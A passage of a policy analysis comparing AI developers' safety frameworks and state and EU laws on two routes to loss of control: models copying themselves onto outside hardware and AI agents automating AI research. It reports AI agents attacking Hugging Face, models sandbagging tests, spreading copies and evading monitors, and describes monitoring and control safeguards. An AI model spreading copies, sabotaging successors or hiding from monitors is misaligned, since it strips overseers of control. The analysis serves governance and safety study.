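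Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems, testing its models' alignment, and trying ambitious new approaches to security. The recommendations are stricter and say a developer should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced governments couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, that its own staff couldn't either, and that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.

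Anthropic doesn't promise to meet those recommendations if other companies don't, because it thinks a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in the lead. It commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model above the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, while its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither situation seems likely soon, because several companies are close together and there is no agreed standard of safety.

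The one firmer consequence is outside review. If a risk report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and may publish criticism of it. The policy also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. This matters for the redesign route, where the dangerous model may never reach customers.

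ARA now appears only in the changelog. The nearest current threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, such as a model that could secretly manipulate the training of its successors. This threshold might cover a model that started hidden copies of itself in Anthropic's data center, but it does not clearly cover one that was only able to spread across rented servers.

### OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, put both routes in a category called "model autonomy". A model qualified as Critical, the highest level, if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with little human direction, copy its own weights out of the company, or do AI research without human help.

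The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a Research Category, as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction.

OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk from it meets five criteria:

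1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause this harm in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent it after a certain point.

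A Tracked Category has two levels, High and Critical. Before releasing a model that might reach a new level, OpenAI runs automated tests, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

For self-improvement, OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a research agent of superhuman ability or a large and lasting increase in the pace of progress. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

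OpenAI sets no levels for ARA and requires no tests or safeguards for it. It promises to study the threat, develop ways to measure it and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The only response it lists is making ARA a Tracked Category, and it doesn't specify what a model would have to do to trigger that change. In November 2026, the assessment of abilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but still none on replication.

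That document also announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI has released with that rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting this. He describes the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks as more than nothing, but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

The rating may have come late. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, had reported in September that OpenAI said agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. That sounds like at least one capable assistant for each researcher, though three days of routine work may be worth less than one day from a good engineer. OpenAI may also have rated internal models High before it released one.

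Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires tighter security, mainly to protect the weights. In the framework's table of categories, only a High rating for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes this limitation and calls the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate. The omission is surprising because an agent that does AI research has unusual opportunities to tamper with the next model. A passage on long-range autonomy partly addresses the omission by suggesting a report on misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in any category.

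In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It treats loss of control as a risk in its own right and divides it into three tiers, which OpenAI describes as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Something like replication appears once, in a top-tier example of a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". No published replication test has included active countermeasures, so it would be hard to show that a model could do this.

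OpenAI's list of possible causes of loss of control mentions self-improvement twice but does not mention self-replication. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a similar document on METR's website, lists both.

### Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a level that closely matched the copying route. A model would reach it by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped this level in the next version, in February 2025, but kept its levels for AI research and added two for deceptive models.

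Version 3.0, from September 2025, has two levels for AI research. The acceleration level applies when the use of AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, which suggests it doesn't consider the acceleration level met.

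The levels for misalignment concern a model's ability to understand its situation and act without detection. At the lower level, the company can't rule out that a model without added safeguards could seriously undermine human control. At the higher level, it can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind (2025) reports, in an update to its announcement of version 3.0, that in April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

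The misalignment levels don't fully replace the old level for copying. A model might be good at renting servers and running copies of itself on them but bad at hiding its plans from a monitor. It would have reached the 2024 level but wouldn't reach either misalignment level. If someone stole its weights, it would no longer matter that the model was bad at hiding its plans from Google's monitors.

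Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, kept both routes in the framework it developed with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework treats self-replication and uncontrolled AI research as separate risks, and the laboratory tests models for each. The results place a model in one of three zones. Models in the green zone need only routine monitoring, and those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the framework calls for suspending its development or release.

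This laboratory often publishes its weights and can't shut down other people's copies, so replication may matter more to it. Its framework shows that a developer can test for both routes without putting them in one category, but not how the laboratory would act on a red result.

| Route | Developer | Status | Threshold | Required test | Required safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anthropic | Trigger in 2023, checkpoint in 2024, now only in the changelog | None | None specific to replication | None specific to replication |
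| Copying | OpenAI | Research Category | None | None | None |
| Copying | Google DeepMind | Own level in 2024, dropped in 2025 | None | None specific to replication | None specific to replication |
| Copying | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Separate risk | Yellow and red lines | Replication tests | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red |
| Redesign | Anthropic | Threshold, met in November 2026 | AI could replace all researchers, or progress doubles | Assessment in regular risk reports | Planned logging, security and alignment work; outside review of heavily redacted reports |
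| Redesign | OpenAI | Tracked Category | High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Automated tests before relevant releases | High: tighter security. Critical: halt until safeguards exist |
| Redesign | Google DeepMind | Two critical levels | Progress well above the historical rate, or full automation of a team's work | Early-warning tests | Security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
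| Redesign | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Separate risk | Yellow and red lines | Tests of uncontrolled AI research | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red |

### When the research thresholds apply

OpenAI and Anthropic would react to very different amounts of acceleration. Under the pace criterion for OpenAI's Critical level, the time it takes to produce a new generation of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, must fall to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and stay there for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of pace, and the company may count a doubling it expects.

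In Anthropic's example, training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year. If progress were five times as fast, training would become about 59,000 times as effective (9⁵) in the same period. OpenAI measures pace differently, so the comparison is rough, but a company whose rate of progress had tripled would be well past Anthropic's threshold and well short of the pace in OpenAI's.

One objection to OpenAI's Critical level is that the company would recognize it too late. If a new generation takes four weeks and the pace has to last four months, OpenAI would have built about four generations before it met the threshold for halting. Earlier models could have helped train and test all of them, and halting would not remove any faults those models had passed on.

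OpenAI calls the pace of progress a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. Developing such an agent could trigger a halt before progress had sped up. However, OpenAI would have to recognize that the agent was superhuman, and research tests are best at measuring work that a program can check. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Under the framework, OpenAI would respond by finding tests that overcome sandbagging or by assuming the highest ability the model might plausibly have.

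OpenAI's framework also requires extra safeguards before a model meets the definition, if OpenAI forecasts during development that the model will reach Critical. The company took a similar step for cybersecurity in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

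The halt in the Astra case still allowed work that met the new requirements to continue, and in November OpenAI released two models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The framework allows this because development must stop only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company itself decides what is adequate. For cybersecurity, it can at least have outsiders attack its defenses. It would be much harder to show that people still understood a research process that had become five times as fast.

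### The case for dropping replication

OpenAI said it separated self-improvement from ARA in 2025 because the two need different tests and because the threat models for ARA (detailed accounts of how it would cause severe harm) were not yet mature. The need for different tests explains why they became separate categories, but not why OpenAI tracks only one of them.

The argument from immaturity is weaker now than it was in 2025. The replication experiments of 2026 had a clear measure of success, which self-improvement still lacks, and they showed concretely part of how replication could lead to harm. That harm could also be impossible to remedy, since people might never find every copy.

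Severity is a better reason for caution. Even the $100 billion in damage that Halstead and Righetti estimated for worse versions of the 2017 worms is below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. To cross that threshold, copies would have to do more than spread. They might, for example, attack power grids or help make weapons, but OpenAI tracks hacking and weapons-related abilities separately. It's also debatable whether the harm would be net new, since computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage long before 2021, though they couldn't devise new attacks as they spread.

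Like replication, self-improvement doesn't cause severe harm directly. OpenAI tracks it because new dangers, including dangers to human control of the AI itself, could appear faster than the company can identify them. Replication could also make other dangers worse, because a harmful model is harder to stop once it can keep copies of itself running. If an indirect effect is enough to classify self-improvement as a severe risk, the same argument should at least be considered for replication.

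Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the downgrade for a more general reason. He thinks a policy of defending only "against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially for autonomous replication. A capable AI might spread in a way no one had described beforehand. But a company can't design a test or a safeguard around a threat it can't describe. It could avoid this difficulty by testing every new model for replication and investigating further when the results jump, which doesn't require a complete account of how the harm would happen.

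Anthropic instead dropped it because, it concluded, replication at the level it had first considered didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. This fits Richard Ngo's view that researchers adopted ARA mainly because it was a convenient benchmark. Small open-weight models can now copy themselves onto poorly defended servers in tests, and no catastrophe has followed. But a company can raise a threshold that is too low. Anthropic could, for example, have required stronger safeguards for a model that can keep copies running for weeks while people try to remove them, though its current policy has no such threshold.

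Freely available models also weaken the case for a replication threshold. If anyone can download a model that replicates, restricting another model with the same ability prevents little additional harm. OpenAI's framework allows for this kind of argument, since it lets the company adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the competitor. The argument is weaker for a model more capable than the open ones, because such a model could find more ways to spread and resist removal for longer.

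The companies may also see a greater danger inside their own data centers. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it said its concerns about AI research generally involve sabotage by AI systems within the company and don't depend on anyone stealing the weights. This is a good reason to prioritize the redesign route but a weaker reason to stop testing for replication, since unauthorized copies inside a company could be part of the sabotage.

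### What the cybersecurity thresholds cover

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a Research Category, excludes replication that also relies on an ability from a Tracked Category. An agent that breaks into a server to install a copy of itself therefore belongs mainly under cybersecurity. Nearly all the best-known replication experiments of 2026 involved hacking or hijacked devices, so what remains in the Research Category is agents that earn money, rent hardware and resist shutdown without hacking or hijacking devices.

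The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on hacking and coordination and did not need to replicate. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that month that some experts thought the models might have reached OpenAI's most dangerous risk category. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI responded with stronger barriers between research programs and the internet and fewer standing permissions inside the company's network, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These measures would also make it harder for a model to copy itself. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

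OpenAI also greatly expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it had not monitored every internal run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, automated monitors check all uses of Astra with tools, as well as all tool-based training and tests of models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

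These measures help against both routes. Barriers to the internet make it harder for a model to take its weights elsewhere, and monitoring can reveal an attempt to start unauthorized copies or to tamper with a training run. But monitoring would miss a copy that runs outside the monitored software, so the company also has to check what its chips are running.

The cybersecurity thresholds are less useful for measuring how well a model can spread. OpenAI's High level covers attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the automated discovery of important flaws. A replicator might need neither if it can find enough machines with known weaknesses, as Guan and colleagues' adaptive worm did.

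Hacking is also only one of the skills involved in copying. Nearly all of Claude's improvement in the Palisade tests came from installing the model after the break-in, so a test that stopped at the break-in would have missed it. Such a test also would not measure whether an agent can pay for its own hardware or return after someone shuts it down.

The gap matters most when a company considers publishing a model's weights. Under OpenAI's framework, such a release is a reason for a new assessment, in which testers should consider what other people could achieve by training the model further. They must assess its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, but they don't have to test whether it can keep copies of itself running, even though the company could never recall those copies.

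## Which safeguards and laws fit which route

People can stop a model from spreading by guarding its weights, keeping it off hardware or removing the copies. To control redesign, they have to slow down or closely watch work that AI companies badly want done. Few measures address both routes, and current laws cover copying and redesign mostly under the general heading of loss of control.

### Safeguards against copying

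The earliest place to stop a copy is inside the developer's own network. Clymer and colleagues recommend security strong enough to prevent AI systems from copying their own software out of that network and well-funded attackers from stealing it. They expect this to take years. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

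Guarding a closed model's weights stops helping once a model of similar ability is public, because people can download that one instead of stealing the closed one. The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so guarding the weights delays the spread of a closed model's abilities by roughly that long. That may still be enough time to fix many of the security flaws the model can find.

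An escaped copy may need to rent hardware, so cloud companies can check who their customers are. Every model tested in RepliBench failed a bank's identity check, but those models date from 2025 or earlier, and a human accomplice can pass such a check for a copy. A cloud company could also compare the files on its machines with the fingerprint of a stolen model, but compressing the weights would change the fingerprint. If the weights are public, many paying customers run the same file, so a match doesn't identify an escaped copy, and the company has to judge customers by what they do with the model.

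Makers of cheap networked devices can give each one its own password and keep sending security updates. Britain has banned universal default passwords on such products since April 2024. Passwords would have blocked the opening Anthropic's researchers left in their test of a worm on Android-like devices. This safeguard holds up best after a model's weights are released, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whichever model attacks. But public weights let many more people look for other flaws, and better small models make more devices worth hijacking. Devices that no longer get updates remain open to attack.

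If copies spread anyway, someone has to find them and shut them down. The AI Security Institute warned that autonomous replication may be especially hard to reverse, which makes early detection important. A plan would have to specify how to recognize a copy, who can order a hosting company to shut down a server, and whom to call in other countries. If the model is closed and was stolen, this work could in principle end when the last copy is gone. But anyone can start a new population from an open-weight model's file, so finding and removing copies has to become a permanent service, like security companies' protection against ordinary malware.

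### Safeguards against redesign

"Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development" came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Clymer and colleagues set two thresholds and recommend safeguards for developers to have ready before reaching each one.

A company reaches Threshold One when going without AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI may already be there, since its agents reportedly do three days of work for every day a researcher works. If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would lose three quarters of its output without the agents. It would lose at most half by laying off half the staff, even if the agents those people supervised stopped too. An agent's day is probably worth less, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

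By then, staff should thoroughly understand how their models are trained and tested, and they shouldn't let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. This limits unsupervised research, because agents may run the experiments but people must still be able to explain the parts that matter for safety. The developer should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing without permission, such as for a training run. The same tools could reveal unauthorized copies, so they help against both routes.

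AI agents reach Threshold Two if they could develop catastrophic abilities, such as designing weapons that kill tens of millions of people, within about a year. They must be able to do this with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. If a training run costs $500 million, the limit would be $50 billion, far more than a thief or an escaped copy could easily get. AI agents could therefore reach the threshold inside a large company long before an escaped model could improve itself in the same way.

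At this point, Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their governments quickly about any catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. Governments could also test those models continuously and interview technical staff.

Regular reports on how much research is automated would help governments anticipate the threshold, but companies measure different things. Anthropic has reported the share of code that Claude writes, while Google DeepMind has reported the share of code changes that need a person. Neither figure measures how much slower research would be without AI. Threshold One comes closer, but a company would have to estimate it.

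Outside evaluators could check such estimates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every leading company give these evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do for government supervisors. The evaluators would report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Examining training matters for redesign because a fault may enter the next model long before anyone tests it. Anthropic committed to the arrangement on its own and has begun working with such evaluators.

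### Waiting before the next model

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they asked for the ability to slow development, not for a pause. Their reason was that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

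Four months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law under which a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

A waiting period slows fast research proportionally more than slow research. If each generation takes 180 days and depends on the one before, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If research becomes ten times as fast, a generation takes 18 days without the wait and 78 days with it, more than four times as long. The wait gives people time to test the new model before it can affect its successor, but research doesn't stop, because the older model can keep working.

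Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses his group's model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are middle values from very wide ranges and are based on a wait that applies to every small improvement, starting in January 2027. A law limited to "significantly greater" capabilities could achieve less, because a company might release a series of modest upgrades that never trigger it.

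Lifland thinks limiting the computing used for AI research is more promising than blocking models that cross a capability threshold without enough safety work. A computing limit would also slow the older models' research. Inspectors may find it easier to count chips than to judge capabilities, but they would still have to distinguish chips used for research from chips used to serve customers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. Both proposals leave such details open.

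Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days for its own models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would add 84 days over six generations, even if no progress happens during the waits. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That is much more than Lifland's estimate, partly because Häggström deliberately ignores the work that older models would continue to do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

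### Objections to a pacing law

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would favor the large companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models. He thinks the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

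This is a serious objection to mandatory audits for every developer. It has less force against the waiting period, which wouldn't burden a company whose models don't advance the frontier. Lawmakers could exempt small models from the whole plan. The plan could still fit the redesign route well, but it would do nothing about copying by small downloadable models, which are the most likely to spread on household devices.

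In September, Sacks told companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves, without an antitrust exemption or a government approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He expects product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes, to keep them careful. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026.

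Liability works best when a victim can identify a company whose product did the damage. If a stranger releases an agent built on a free model, the victim may find nobody able to pay. In the redesign route, the dangerous model may never become a product, and compensation would come too late once people have lost control. Voluntary restraint can fall short of what a company's own leader wants. Anthropic's 14 days are fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei, its CEO, wants for everyone, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors.

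In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the proposal for the opposite reason. He wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His objection is a reason to let a public agency set the waiting period, as Amodei's November plan would.

### How a safeguard can miss the other route

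Even if a company protects its weights perfectly from theft, its AI agents can still train one model after another on the company's own chips. Customer checks by cloud companies don't apply either, because the company isn't renting the chips. The staff may therefore lose control of a system even though no copy has left the company.

Now suppose that all the leading laboratories stop their research on January 1, when a thousand unauthorized copies of a downloaded model are running on rented machines and doubling every 60 days, as in the earlier example. The pause doesn't slow the doubling, because the copies aren't training anything, and by late December there are 64,000 of them. The pause still helps a little, because the copies can't switch to better models from those laboratories and the laboratories' staff can work on defenses.

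Amodei supports pacing partly because of a danger close to the copying route. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Slower progress would delay such agents, but people could still download the weaker ones that are already available.

A single measure can also help much more against one route than the other. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues. The delay may matter more for security, because the company moved staff to that work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

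### What the laws name

| Law | Self-replication | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named | Named | Assess the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level |
| California's SB 53 | Not named | Not named | Named | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, and summarize risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not named | Not named | Named | Much the same, with faster incident reports |

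The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to covering both routes. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The chapter lists self-replication and the automation of AI research among the abilities that can make a model dangerous. It also mentions self-replication, and AI that creates or improves other AI, as possible causes of loss of control.

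CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that loss of control is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to add safeguards and assess it again until it is acceptable. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't ignore replication, even if its own safety framework has no threshold for it. But the Code doesn't set a level of replication or research ability that makes a particular safeguard compulsory, so the developer has a lot of discretion.

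The Code specifically requires developers to report a serious security breach within five days, including a model taking its own weights out. They must also protect their weights, unless a more capable model is already available for download. That exemption makes sense for copying but fits redesign less well, because tampering with a model inside a company can be dangerous even if outsiders can download a more capable one. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so it is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only for its own research.

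California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. This counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and how they protect unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

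Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Copies that spread unnoticed across home devices might meet neither condition. The duty to protect weights ends when the developer releases them, and the law requires no plan for finding copies afterward.

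For redesign, the most useful part of SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries could reveal that research agents were getting around human oversight. But the provision doesn't require a company to disclose how much of its research is automated, or to wait before using a new model.

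The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to mentioning redesign. It would have required developers to test whether someone could use a model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments made the act similar to SB 53, including in how it covers loss of control. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident once the act takes effect in January 2027.

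Amodei's proposed federal law would go further on redesign than either state law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Lotz quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI also want more than those laws require. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a common pace, and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.
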